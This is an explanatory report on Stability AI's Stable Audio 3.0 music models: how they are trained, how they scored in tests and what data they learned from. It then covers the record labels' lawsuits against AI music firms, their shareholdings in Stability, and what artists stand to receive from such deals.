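Digital audio is a list of measurements called samples, 44,100 a second for each stereo channel. The longest piece Stable Audio 3.0 can make lasts 6 minutes 20 seconds, or 380 seconds:

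380 seconds × 44,100 = 16,758,000 samples per channel

16,758,000 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 4,090 compressed frames

The sound is compressed by an autoencoder, which has an encoder that shrinks the sound and a decoder that rebuilds it. *SAME* (Parker, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the one Stability built for these models. The encoder cuts the sound into patches of 256 samples per channel and groups the patches in sets of 16. It adds a blank slot to each group and passes everything through a transformer, a neural network in which each item in a sequence can draw on the others. The transformer fills the slot with a summary of the patches around it. The encoder keeps only the filled slots, and each becomes a frame that stands for 256 × 16 = 4,096 samples. The decoder reverses the process. It gives each frame 16 blank slots, and a second transformer fills them with patches of sound.

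Each frame is a list of 256 numbers, so the data shrinks by less than a factor of 4,096. The 33.5 million samples in both channels of the longest piece become about a million numbers, a 32-fold reduction. But the number of frames has a greater effect on the amount of computation. The generator is also a transformer, and it compares every frame with every other, so this part of the work grows with the square of the length. With 4,090 frames, there are about 17 million pairs. Stability's previous long-form design kept 21.5 frames per second of music, twice as many, and would need four times as many comparisons for the same piece. Comparing raw samples would involve about 280 trillion pairs.

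Generating the whole piece at once also helps make the music coherent. *Long-form music generation with latent diffusion* (Evans, Zukowski and colleagues, 2024) found that its model produced well-structured music only after training on pieces of up to 4 minutes 45 seconds. A model trained only on 30-second excerpts has no examples of how a piece's opening relates to its ending.

Heavy compression can lose detail, and it can also produce frames that sound fine when decoded but are hard for a generator to imitate. Parker and colleagues addressed the second problem by training the autoencoder on several tasks besides rebuilding the sound. For example, it must produce frames from which a very simple predictor can read the notes and the left-right balance, and which a small generator trained alongside it can easily model. In a short trial, tracks generated with these additions scored 3.87 on an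 automatic measure of musical quality, compared with 3.25 for a conventional autoencoder at the same compression. The accuracy of the rebuilt sound hardly changed.

In a listening test, 12 people rated music that had been compressed and reconstructed by autoencoders, on a scale from 0 to 100. The larger version of Stability's autoencoder scored 82.2 and the best rival 77.6, compared with 97.6 for the untouched original. The ratings varied so much that the lead over the rival is uncertain. The smaller version, made to run on ordinary processors, scored 66.1, less than the autoencoder in Stable Audio Open. One user, thepatch, offers a free add-on, *SAME-L Decoder LoRA*, to remove high-frequency squeaks from the larger version's output.

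### Learning to turn noise into music

Stability trains the generator, called a diffusion transformer, with a method known as flow matching. Each training example starts with the compressed frames of a real recording, x₀, and an equal amount of random noise, ε. The software mixes them:

xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

Here t sets the amount of noise, from 0 for the clean recording to 1 for nothing but noise. The model receives the mixture, the value of t and a description of the recording. It has to predict the "velocity", ε − x₀, which is the direction from the recording to the noise. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make this quantity as small as possible, on average:

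‖v(xₜ, t, c) − (ε − x₀)‖²

Here v is the model's prediction, and c is everything the user supplies, such as the text and the length. The double bars denote the size of the error. The model predicts the direction of the noise, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction over a very large number of recordings and noise levels.

Predicting the direction lets a model recover the original. For example, if x₀ is 2, ε is −1 and t is 0.25, the mixture is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−1) = 1.25, and the velocity is −1 − 2 = −3. A model that is given 1.25 and correctly predicts −3 can recover x₀, because 1.25 − 0.25 × (−3) = 2.

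Real predictions are less exact because many different recordings could have produced the same noisy mixture. The model's best guess is an average of the possibilities and is reliable only for a short distance. Ordinary generation therefore starts from pure noise, takes a small step in the predicted direction, predicts again, and repeats this 50 to 100 times.

Evans and colleagues add more noise to longer recordings during training because a given amount of noise hides less of a long recording than of a short one. This happens because neighbouring frames of music resemble each other.

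T5Gemma, a language model from Google, converts the text prompt into numbers, which the music model receives along with the requested length. The previous version, Stable Audio 2.5, always generated 190 seconds and filled the unneeded part with silence, so a 20-second clip took as long to generate as a full track. The new models generate only the requested length plus six seconds of silence, which prevents an abrupt ending and can be trimmed by the software.

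### From 50 steps to eight

Fifty steps take several seconds even on a data-centre chip, which is slow for a musician trying out ideas. Two further rounds of training reduce the number of steps.

The distillation warm-up begins with two copies of the trained model. One, the teacher, stays fixed and turns noise into music in 15 careful steps. The other, the student, sees a half-finished state from somewhere along that path and has to jump straight to the teacher's final result. Its loss is the squared difference between the two:

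‖(xₜ − t · v(xₜ, t, c)) − teacher's result‖²

The expression in brackets is the same calculation that recovered the 2 in the example above. After 10,000 training steps, the student can jump to the end from any point, but the results lack fine detail. If a drum hit could fall slightly early or slightly late, the guess with the lowest squared error is a blur of both.

Adversarial post-training puts the detail back. It drops the teacher and adds a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell real recordings from generated ones. The discriminator gives a realism score, D, to a real recording and to a generated one with the same description. The generator then tries to reduce

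log(1 + e^(D(real) − D(generated)))

which falls as its own output scores higher relative to the real recording. The discriminator is trained to widen the gap again. A blurred drum hit is easy to spot as fake, so the generator has to commit to one version. It also learns from real recordings at this stage, and can therefore become better than the teacher it first copied.

Two more checks keep the output faithful to the prompt. The discriminator must detect when a recording is paired with the wrong description, so it cannot rely on sound quality alone. A separate network rewards the generator when the text and music match.

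The finished model could produce a track from pure noise in one step, but that step is the hardest to get right. Stability instead uses eight steps of what it calls ping-pong sampling. The model predicts the clean music, the software adds fresh noise at a lower level than before, and the model predicts again. Because each round starts from a new mixture of music and noise, later rounds can correct early mistakes.

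The medium model took 3.87 seconds to generate two minutes of music with the original 50 steps and 0.78 seconds with eight. The quality also improved. Fréchet audio distance (FAD), which measures how far the statistics of generated music are from those of real music, fell from 0.143 to 0.107. With one step, the model took 0.27 seconds, but its FAD rose to 0.258.

### The four models

| | Small | Small SFX | Medium | Large |
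|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes | Music | Sound effects | Both | Both |
| Longest output | 2 min | 2 min | 6 min 20 s | 6 min 20 s |
| Parameters in the generator | 459 million | 459 million | 1.4 billion | 2.7 billion |
| Time for the longest output, on an Nvidia H200 | 0.44 s | 0.44 s | 1.31 s | 1.80 s |
| Peak graphics memory | 2.4 GB | 2.4 GB | 6.5 GB | 9.0 GB |
| Open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

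The H200 is a data-centre chip that few musicians own, so the memory figures are more useful to them. The medium model fits on a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory. The small model doesn't need a graphics card. It generates two minutes of music in about six seconds on the main processor of a MacBook Pro with an M4 chip. Stability split the small model in two because training it on sound effects made its music less coherent.

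Customers can use the large model through Stability's servers or, with an enterprise licence, run it on their own. In *Meet Stable Audio 3.0, the model family built for artistic experimentation*, Stability AI promises instructions for LoRA training of the small and medium models, a way of adapting a model to a particular collection of recordings that takes relatively little computing power. A record company could in principle use this to adapt the medium model to its own catalogue without giving Stability any recordings.

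### Inpainting

Inpainting, a term borrowed from image editing, regenerates a chosen part of a track and leaves the rest alone. A producer who likes most of a generated track but not the bridge can replace the bridge without starting again. The user marks the frames to keep with a 1 and the frames to replace with a 0. The model receives these marks together with the compressed audio of the parts to keep, so it can fit the new material to the music on either side. It can also replace several passages at once or continue a recording past its end.

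The models learned this during their main training. In 80% of examples they generated all of the audio, in 10% they filled between one and ten gaps, and in the last 10% they continued the audio from its opening alone. Training counts errors on kept and regenerated frames separately, so that errors in a short gap are not outweighed by those in the long stretch of music around it.

Evans and colleagues tested this on two-minute tracks by removing between 2% and 20% of each. The medium model's edited tracks had a FAD of 0.046, and replacing two passages instead of one made no difference. Continuing a track from a short opening was harder, with a FAD of 0.074, because there is no later music for the model to match. The small model did worse on both tasks, and its joins were less smooth. None of these tests involved a producer in a real session, so it is unknown how often the edits are good enough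 to use.

### How good is the music?

In the main test, the models generated two minutes of music for each of 424 descriptions of instrumental tracks from a public dataset. Besides FAD, Evans and colleagues report a CLAP score, which measures how closely the sound matches the text. They also asked 14 people to rate samples, apparently on the usual scale from 1 to 5. The comparison models were ACE-Step 1.5 and DiffRhythm 2, which are both downloadable, and Stability's previous version.

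| | FAD (lower is better) | CLAP (higher is better) | Overall quality | Match to text | Musicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffRhythm 2 | 0.293 | 0.158 | 3.05 | 2.10 | 2.60 |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | 0.193 | 0.321 | 3.35 | 3.30 | 3.15 |
| Stable Audio 2.5 | 0.106 | 0.395 | 3.90 | 4.30 | 3.70 |
| Stable Audio 3.0 Small | 0.145 | 0.393 | 3.20 | 3.60 | 3.15 |
| Stable Audio 3.0 Medium | 0.107 | 0.390 | 4.20 | 4.25 | 4.15 |
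| Stable Audio 3.0 Large | 0.101 | 0.393 | 3.95 | 3.80 | 4.30 |

The medium and large models clearly beat the two outside rivals. Their advantage over Stable Audio 2.5 is mostly in musicality (coherent melody and harmony), and the older model matched the text slightly better than either of them. There were 14 listeners, and ratings typically varied by almost a full point, so the differences among Stability's three best models are not very reliable. These results are not good evidence that the large model is better than the medium one, which anyone can download.

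The choice of rivals also favours Stability, because both outside models were built to make complete songs with vocals and the test used them only for instrumentals. The CLAP scores may also overstate Stability's performance, because it trained its models to do well on a closely related measure. The listeners' ratings don't have that problem, and they support the same conclusion.

For sound effects, the test used 393 recordings of up to five seconds from the BBC's archive. Listeners gave the medium model 3.65 for quality, against 3.45 for Woosh Flow, the best rival, and 2.95 for Stable Audio Open. A faster version of Woosh took 0.06 seconds per clip, a tenth of the medium model's time, but scored 3.10.

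Evans and colleagues did not compare their models with Suno, a popular commercial service that generates whole songs, although such comparisons are possible. The *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) compares another song generator with Suno V5.5 and three other commercial systems on 339 sets of instructions. Stability's results support its claim to lead among downloadable models for instrumental music, but they do not show how its models compare with the services its paying customers might otherwise choose.

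### No singing, and other limits

Stable Audio 3.0 does not make songs with vocals. Evans and colleagues describe it throughout as a system for instrumental music and sound effects, and they exclude lyric editing from their work. The company's marketing refers more loosely to a "full six-minute song". Dubspot's *Stable Audio 3 Is Stability AI's Most Useful Audio Release Yet* (2026), a review for music producers, calls the lack of vocals and lyrics the release's "one big caveat".

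For film scores, games and backing tracks, the gap may not matter much. It matters more to record companies, because their most valuable recordings are mostly songs. Warner's planned remix service for fans, for example, would probably need a model that can handle vocals.

The models do best at about two to three minutes. Very long pieces follow the prompt less well, and the medium model's CLAP score drops from 0.390 at two minutes to 0.275 at its maximum length. The researchers suspect from informal listening that the long recordings in the training data are mostly ambient or classical, so a six-minute punk track may drift towards one of those genres. Scores are also worse for 20-second clips, which the researchers attribute to the short training examples being mostly loops.

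### What is in the training data?

Stability AI says in its launch post that it trained all four models on "fully licensed data", while the paper describes the data as "licensed and Creative Commons". The descriptions are compatible, since a Creative Commons licence is a form of permission, but they cover quite different arrangements with the people who made the recordings.

Stability AI's *Stable Audio 3 Medium*, the public documentation for that model, gives a total of 1,278,902 recordings:

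| Source | Recordings | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| AudioSparx | 806,284 | Negotiated licence |
| Freesound | 266,324 | CC-0: the owner waives all rights |
| Freesound | 194,840 | CC-BY: free to use with credit |
| Freesound | 11,454 | CC Sampling+: an older licence for sampling and remixing |

AudioSparx is a library of production music, which is background music sold to broadcasters and advertisers. Its portion of the training data also contains sound effects and separate instrument tracks. Music makes up 66% of the files but 94% of the data by size, because the effects are short. Freesound is a website where people share recordings, mostly of sounds rather than finished music, so the models must have learned about music mostly from AudioSparx.

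The library's owners negotiated terms with Stability and received a share of revenue for the first Stable Audio. Freesound's contributors had only chosen a public licence when they uploaded their recordings, in many cases probably before anyone was training music generators. Stability publishes a list of credits but does not mention paying the contributors.

Stability also screened the Freesound recordings, because uploaders don't always own what they upload. Software flagged any file that seemed to contain at least 30 seconds of music, and an outside company checked the flagged files for copyrighted material, which Stability then removed. This process would catch a whole pop song, but it could miss a ten-second excerpt or music too obscure for the company to recognise.

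The "fully licensed" claim covers only the training audio. Stability's account of its training data does not cover the text Google used to train T5Gemma, the component that processes the prompt.

#### Is any major record company's catalogue included?

Neither the paper nor the documentation names a recording from Universal, Sony or Warner. The 2024 paper on long-form generation also used exactly 806,284 AudioSparx files, totaling 19,500 hours, and MusicRadar reported the same number of hours for the first Stable Audio in 2023. The negotiated part of the training data therefore seems not to have changed in three years, and Stability had that data long before it announced partnerships with Universal and Warner.

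The Freesound part is equally old. Stability used the same recordings for Stable Audio Open. That model's documentation, Stability AI's *Stable Audio Open 1.0*, lists 472,618 files from Freesound and 13,874 from the Free Music Archive. Stable Audio 3.0 leaves out the Free Music Archive files.

If the major labels licensed their catalogues for training in August 2026, as one French report says, those recordings could only be for a later model. Stability has said it is building a next generation of licensed models for professionals, but it hasn't said what it will train them on.

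#### Do the models copy?

Even when a developer has permission to train on a recording, conditions may still apply if the model reproduces it. For instance, a near-copy of a CC-BY recording would still require credit, which a user could not give without knowing the source. Evans and colleagues write that people can use the models "without legal concerns", but they report no test for copied training material. According to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), few developers of music systems measure copying, although it can be done.

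Stability tested earlier models for copying of training recordings. For *Stable Audio Open* (2024), its researchers generated audio from descriptions in the training data, including 11,000 chosen at random. They used software to find the outputs closest to training recordings, listened to those outputs, and found no copies. They got the same result for the long-form model they trained on AudioSparx.

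*Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (Messina, Ronchini and colleagues, 2025), an independent study from the Politecnico di Milano, also tested Stable Audio Open and got a less reassuring result. The researchers started with 6,000 of the model's training recordings and picked the 60 whose descriptions seemed most likely to trigger copying. The outputs had an average similarity of 0.69 to training recordings, where 1 would be a perfect match. In the example they examined most closely, the generated clip followed the original almost moment by moment.

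The two findings can both be right, because Stability mostly sampled at random while the Milan group searched for the worst cases. The Milan average is weak evidence by itself, since the similarity measure responds to the general character of a sound, and two different recordings of rain would score highly. The moment-by-moment match is stronger evidence that Stable Audio Open can come close to copying under unfavourable conditions, but it doesn't show how often this happens in normal use.

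Messina and colleagues also tried a remedy that steers the model away whenever its output gets too close to a known recording. Average similarity fell to 0.40, but the score for how well the outputs matched their descriptions also fell, from 0.32 to 0.14.

Stable Audio 3.0 uses the same Freesound recordings, so the question about copying applies to it too, though the answer may differ. Its training set is more than twice as large, and research summarised in the tutorial found that this type of model copies more when its training set is smaller. But the new models also have a different architecture and an extra round of training that rewards closeness to real recordings. Stability could answer the question by repeating its 2024 test and adding the Milan group's prompts.

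### The resignation of Ed Newton-Rex

Stability's music team was using licensed recordings while the company publicly argued that it didn't need permission. In autumn 2023, it told the US Copyright Office that training AI models on existing content was "protected by the fair use doctrine", as Complete Music Update (2023) reports. Fair use is an exception in American law that allows some copying without the owner's consent.

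Ed Newton-Rex, who led the audio team, resigned that November over this position. He had earlier founded Jukedeck, a music AI company that TikTok bought. In a statement that Willison (2023) reproduces in part, he argued that generative models can make works that compete with the ones they learned from, so he could not see how training them would qualify as fair use. The effect of copying on the market for the original is one of the factors American courts consider in fair use cases. Newton-Rex also objected on moral grounds, telling the BBC that it was "exploitative" for any AI developer to use creative work without consent (*AI chief quits over 'exploitative' copyright row*).

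He did not accuse his own team of this. The Decoder's *Stability AI Audio Team Leader resigns due to disagreement over fair use* reports that he praised the company for supporting Stable Audio, with its licensed data and revenue share. He complained that the product had not changed the prevailing view inside the company, which had built Stable Diffusion on images scraped from the web.

Since then the company has replaced its management and made licensed data a selling point for music. In practice this is close to what Newton-Rex wanted, but it isn't a change of principle. Stability's 2026 announcements about its music models do not withdraw the fair use argument. A company can believe it has a right to use recordings without permission and still buy licences because its customers prefer them or record companies are quick to sue.

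### The plugin

A week before the funding round, Stability announced a plugin for digital audio workstations, its latest attempt to interest professionals in the models. According to Stability AI's *Sharing a new way to work with Stable Audio*, the musician loads the plugin on a track like an instrument, types a description and chooses a length. The plugin matches the session's tempo, places the result on the track like any other audio, and keeps several attempts in a list for comparison. A new web version lets users mix several tracks and ask for changes in ordinary language, such as less bass or a later build-up.

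Both are test versions. Stability AI's *Stable Audio DAW Plugin Guide* says the plugin runs only on Macs at first, in programs such as Logic Pro and Ableton Live. The plugin includes the medium and sound-effects models, which run on the user's computer, and connects to Stability's servers for the large one. It can generate only from text. A later update is due to add inpainting, which should be the most useful feature inside a session, along with support for Windows and Pro Tools, a standard program in professional studios.

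Google's music research group Magenta had already released The Infinite Crate, a plugin for Google's Lyria model, and later made its code free for anyone to modify. Suno has addressed the same need with Suno Studio, a workstation that runs in a browser, instead of a plugin.

### Where did Stability say that a licensed product has to be better?

In its strongest statement of strategy, Stability says that responsibly trained models are "not enough on their own" and that AI made with artists in mind will win only if a licensed platform gives users a better experience than an unlicensed one. Music Business Worldwide quoted this in its report on the August funding round and attributed it to Stability's press release.

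The statement does not appear in the release on Stability AI's website or in the newswire copy. Stability wrote it to promote a set of music models, in its May 2026 post launching Stable Audio 3.0, three months before the record companies' investment became public. The reporter may have combined the post with the release or received a longer version of the release.

Stability has not yet proved its case by its own standard. Its published tests show that licensed production music and free recordings are enough to train a very good instrumental model, but they don't compare the experience of using its products with that of using any commercial rival's. Musicians who want vocals still have to get them elsewhere.

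## Why would record companies buy shares in an AI company?

The three majors were suing AI music companies before they bought shares in Stability, and two of them still are. A record company can sue an AI developer, settle with it, license music to it for a fee or a share of revenue, or own part of it. By the start of December 2026 the majors had done all of these, often with different companies at the same time:

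| | Suno | Udio | Klay | Stability AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Suing | Settled and licensed, October 2025 | Licensed | Partnership and shares |
| Sony | Suing | Suing | Licensed | Shares |
| Warner | Settled and licensed, November 2025 | Settled and licensed, November 2025 | Licensed | Partnership and shares |

### The lawsuits

On 24 June 2024 all three major record labels sued Suno in Massachusetts and Udio in New York, alleging that both companies had trained their song generators on recordings without permission. Crowell & Moring's *Major American Music Labels Sue Generative AI Music Platforms* (2024) describes the litigation as the first of its kind over generated music. In one of the labels' examples, a request for 1950s rock and roll with an energetic male singer produced 29 pieces reminiscent of Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode".

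A label that sues gets documents about what the defendant copied, and if it wins, it gets damages and perhaps an injunction. But a judge or jury decides the result, and a loss could let AI developers use recordings without paying.

The documents have already expanded the dispute with Suno. The 2024 case covers 560 recordings. Universal and Sony then learned that Suno had used "millions" of their recordings and asked to add about 61,000 to the case, but the judge said the additional recordings belonged in a parallel case. The labels filed that case on 18 September 2026 and listed 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

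American law lets a court award up to $150,000 for each work a defendant wilfully infringed, so the maximum is $84 million in the 2024 case and about $9 billion in the 2026 case. Courts seldom award that much. At the usual minimum of $750 a work, damages in the 2026 case would be $45 million.

PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno admits downloading training audio from YouTube and building its models from millions of recordings. Suno argues that this was fair use. On 30 October it asked the court to pause the 2026 case until the judge rules on fair use in the 2024 case. The motions asking him to rule are due by 22 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), so a decision is unlikely before the second half of that year.

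The judge may also have to decide whether the labels can claim for "market dilution", the harm to human-made music from large numbers of AI tracks. Another claim concerns the code YouTube uses to make its audio hard to download. If that code counts as a technical lock, Suno may be liable for bypassing it even if the training was lawful.

The labels got some encouragement in September 2026, when a federal appeals court rejected a fair use defence in another AI training case. Their trade bodies had supported the winner, the publisher Thomson Reuters, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). But the losing company had built a legal research tool, not a song generator, and the ruling doesn't bind the court in Massachusetts.

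Sony is the only major record company still suing Udio, and it seems to have filed a second suit in July 2026. Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reports that Sony brought another New York case over thousands of recordings after a judge refused to expand the original case.

#### The German ruling

On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, in its case against the AI music company Suno. GEMA alleged that Suno had stored and used six songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5", in a form hardly distinguishable from the originals, according to n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026).

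The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) lists the four kinds of infringement the court found. Suno had copied the songs for training in the United States, stored them in its model, offered that model to the public, and reproduced the songs in its output. The judges spent 30 pages on American fair use law because the training took place in the United States, but still ruled for GEMA. They compared the model to an MP3 file, which loses some detail but still contains the song.

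Suno may no longer copy the songs or train on them without permission, and it must disclose the related profits. The court has not yet decided on damages, and the judgment is not final, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the music site laut.de. Suno disagrees with the ruling and is considering an appeal.

GEMA represents compositions, not recordings, so the record companies get no money directly from the ruling. But the ruling does make it riskier for Suno to keep operating without licences, at least in Germany.

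### Settlements and licences

A label that settles with an AI company usually gets money for past copying, and it can demand changes to the product that a court might not order. Universal settled with Udio on 29 October 2025. Warner settled with Udio on 19 November (Bloomberg Government, *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio*, 2025) and with Suno six days later.

Warner got Suno to agree to shut down its original model and build a new one with licensed music, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). Suno's law firm, Latham & Watkins, announced that Suno also bought Songkick, a concert-listings service, from Warner.

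The new models, v6, came out in September 2026. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, wrote to staff that artists and songwriters would share in revenue from Suno's more than two million paying subscribers. According to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026), Suno said its agreements with rights holders include revenue sharing but declined to disclose the terms.

Universal and Sony allege in their September suit that Suno found a roundabout way to train its v6 model on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). Suno had presented v6 as made in partnership with the music industry (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*). A settlement with one major label therefore doesn't protect an AI company from suits by the others.

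The other majors, Universal and Sony, don't know what Warner agreed to with Suno. They asked the court for the agreement, but a magistrate judge refused in April 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno fights to keep Warner Music settlement terms away from UMG*. They objected that the agreement was a licence for future models as well as a settlement. Suno replied that the terms would give them "a strategic blueprint" for their own negotiations.

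AI companies can get licences without being sued first. Klay signed with all three majors while it was still operating in secret, and *Record Labels Back AI-Music Startup* says the licences cover the training of generative models. Licences also give a label direct control over a product, because the developer can lose the music if it breaks the terms. Udio's planned service, Starstruck, will reportedly require users to choose a participating artist and a recording before they generate anything, and the rights holders will own the results. Universal lets its artists decide whether to take part in AI training, according to Michigan Public's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026).

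In June 2025 the major labels were also seeking a small number of shares in both Suno and Udio, along with licence fees, people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg (Bloomberg Law's *Record Labels in Talks to Settle Fights With AI Firms Udio, Suno* (2025)). The Australian lawyer Kate Haddock had already predicted that many such lawsuits would end in private settlements, perhaps including equity, Stuff (2025) reported that November. Whether any label received shares in Suno or Udio is not public.

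### What could the Stability shares add?

Record companies have an obvious reason to buy shares, which is to profit if the AI company succeeds, but the sums are small for the majors. If Universal paid $6.9 million, the average for the eleven participants in the August round, and its shares became worth ten times as much, its stake in Stability would be worth $69 million. That is less than two days' revenue for Universal, which had revenue of about $3.83 billion in the three months to June 2026.

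The shares would also give a label little protection against losses from AI music. If AI music cut Universal's sales by just 1%, the company would lose about $150 million in revenue a year. To offset that, a label would need a much larger stake, or shares in many AI companies.

Information may be worth more to the labels. If they negotiated access to Stability's financial reports, they could learn what a music model costs to run and what musicians will pay for one, which would help them price licences for other AI developers. Universal and Warner probably learn some of this through their partnerships with Stability. Sony has no announced partnership, so it may have had more to gain from buying shares.

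Shares could also give the labels influence over what Stability builds, but the labels have no seats on its board, and contracts have given them more control over other AI companies. Suno agreed to replace its model in its contract with Warner, and Udio's licences also come with restrictions on its users. If a buyer the labels distrusted tried to acquire Stability, shares would be more useful, but only if the labels had negotiated a veto.

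The labels also benefit because they can cite a licensed developer in court. When American courts weigh market harm in a fair use case, they can consider harm to the licensing market as well as lost sales. If AI companies buy licences, Suno will find it harder to argue that no such market exists.

Warner's agreement with Suno has been of limited use for this. The magistrate wrote that settlements have "little persuasive bearing" on the question, and Suno's lawyers argued that a defendant's fear of losing distorts the price. Klay's licences don't have that problem, and neither does Stability's with the production-music library AudioSparx. But the majors could cite Stability as an example without owning any of it, so their investment helps only by keeping Stability in business. That may matter, because the company could not pay its bills in 2024.

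The example is also awkward because Stability has not withdrawn its own fair use argument. Universal and Sony now own shares in Stability while arguing against fair use in their dispute with Suno. Warner and Sony also sued the AI company Anthropic in August 2026, the same month they invested in Stability.

None of these benefits seems large, but the shares probably cost little. The majors most likely bought them to support a developer that wants to work with them and to learn from it, with profit as a possible bonus. Kyncl called licensing, not ownership, Warner's "most effective lever" for protecting artists.

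### What did the labels do with their Spotify shares?

The major labels acquired shares in Spotify around the time of its 2008 launch, when the streaming service could not operate without their music. Press accounts describe the shares as part of the licensing deal and say the labels paid very little cash for them. When Spotify went public ten years later, the labels could sell their shares.

Music Business Worldwide's *Universal has sold a chunk of Spotify stock for around $467M* (2026) gives figures for all three:

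| | What it sold | Gross proceeds | Artists' share | Artists' unpaid advances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony | Half of its 5.7% stake, 2018 | $768 million | Not stated | Disregarded |
| Warner | Its whole stake, August 2018 | $504 million | 25% | Deducted |
| Universal | Just under a sixth of its 3.1% stake, first half of 2026 | $467 million | About 28% (estimate) | To be disregarded |

Warner's 25% is $126 million. Universal has not published a percentage and says only that payments will follow its royalty policies. Music Business Worldwide calculated the 28% from a takeover proposal by investor Bill Ackman, who estimated what Universal would keep after taxes and payments to artists. On that basis, Universal's artists would get about $131 million from the sales so far.

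The last column of the table was the subject of a dispute. An advance is money that a label pays an artist up front and then recovers from the artist's royalties. Until the label recovers the full amount, the artist has an "unrecouped balance" and normally receives no royalties in cash.

Suppose an artist has an unrecouped balance of $100,000 and is due $10,000 from a sale of Spotify shares. Under Warner's method, the balance falls to $90,000 and the artist gets no money. Under Sony's and Universal's, the artist gets the $10,000 and the balance stays at $100,000. A smaller balance doesn't help an artist whose royalties will never cover the advance, although labels can say that reducing it is also a benefit.

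Taylor Swift wrote that, as a condition of her November 2018 contract with Universal, she had asked for any sale of its Spotify shares to bring artists money that the company could not withhold to recover their advances. She said Universal agreed, on what it believed were "much better terms" than other major labels had given. In April 2026, Universal repeated that artists would share in the proceeds and said its own portion would go first towards buying back Universal shares (Music Business Worldwide's *Universal is selling 50% of its Spotify stake, generating around $1.4 billion* (2026)).

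Universal gained by holding on to its Spotify shares. Sony sold shares in 2018 at prices that valued Spotify at about $27 billion on average, and by August 2026 Spotify's market value was $98 billion. Stability's shareholders have less freedom to choose when to sell, because a private company's shares are hard to sell until somebody buys the company or it lists on a stock exchange.

### What would artists receive from a sale of Stability?

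Imagine that a label owns 2% of Stability when a buyer pays $1 billion for the company. If no other investor has a prior claim on the money, the label receives $20 million. What its artists receive depends on its policy:

- At Warner's 2018 rate of 25%, they would be due $5 million. At the 28% estimated for Universal, they would be due $5.6 million.
- If half of the $5 million went to artists with large unpaid advances, and the label did not disregard those advances, only $2.5 million would reach artists in cash.
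- If the label treated the shares as an ordinary investment, artists would get nothing.

Even $5 million would not go far. Divided equally among 5,000 artists, it would come to $1,000 each.

The label could also choose to share only its profit. If it had paid $6.9 million for its 2%, the profit would be $13.1 million, and a quarter of that is about $3.3 million. If it had bought at a valuation of $1 billion, its 2% would have cost $20 million and there would be no profit. Sharing only the profit would have made little difference with Spotify, because the labels had paid so little for their shares.

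Stability's announcement and the reports of the round by Music Business Worldwide and TNW include no promise from any of the majors to share gains with artists. Universal described sharing the Spotify proceeds as consistent with its "approach to artist compensation", which suggests a general principle, but the statement was about Spotify.

The labels could reasonably argue for treating Stability differently from Spotify. They got their Spotify shares because Spotify needed their artists' recordings, whereas in August 2026 they took part in a funding round alongside investors who own no music. The argument would fail if they also licensed their catalogues to Stability as part of the investment, as one unconfirmed French report says, because the artists' work would then have helped to pay for the shares.

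### Musicians' objections

Musicians can earn less from a deal when their label takes part of the payment in shares. Suppose an AI company offers $10 million in cash for a licence, and the label pays artists a quarter of its cash licence income. The artists get $2.5 million. If the label instead takes $6 million in cash and $4 million in shares, they get $1.5 million, unless the label also gives them part of the equity.

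In June 2025, creators raised this worry about the talks with Suno and Udio. Complete Music Update (2025) reported that artists and songwriters feared a repeat of Spotify's early days, when labels negotiated licences without them. A MusicRadar headline quoted one complaint that "as artists we have zero visibility on what these license details will entail". These complaints came more than a year before the Stability round and concerned other companies.

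The American Federation of Musicians, a union whose members include session players, has sued over the same settlements. Its agreement with the record companies requires them to pay musicians and notify the union when they put a recording to a "new use". The union's *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026), filed on 24 July, alleges that Universal and Warner licensed its members' recordings to Udio and, in Warner's case, Suno without paying the musicians or notifying the union. The union doesn't know the terms, so much of the complaint rests on "information and belief", including its claim that the labels received significant compensation.

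Universal replied that the new-use clause sets no rate and instead uses the rate in whichever other union agreement covers the use. It argued that no union agreement covers AI, so it owes nothing. Warner's parent company accused the union of trying to put "a judicial thumb on the negotiation scales", since the two sides were bargaining over their next contract at the time. A Universal spokesperson said the company strikes AI licensing deals to make sure artists and songwriters are paid.

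At a hearing in July, Judge Edgardo Ramos said the labels were presumably benefiting from the licences and asked why they shouldn't pay the music's authors, according to a union brief described in Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss*. His question was not a ruling, and the labels had asked him to dismiss the case. Even a win for the union might not apply to the Stability shares, because buying shares with cash doesn't use anybody's recording.

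### Does shared ownership limit competition?

The three majors compete to sign artists and license music, and they now own parts of the same AI company, which could affect competition. Shareholders might learn confidential details about one another through Stability, such as what one of them charges to license its catalogue. They might also give Stability better terms than they give its competitors, which would make it harder for a developer without label investors to enter the market.

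Neither problem is apparent in this round. The labels have no board seats, which gives them less opportunity to exchange information through Stability. All three have licensed music to Klay, Universal and Warner have licensed music to Udio, and Warner has licensed music to Suno, so Stability is not getting exclusive access. The risk would grow if Stability signed training licences with all three labels and gave them detailed reports about its business.

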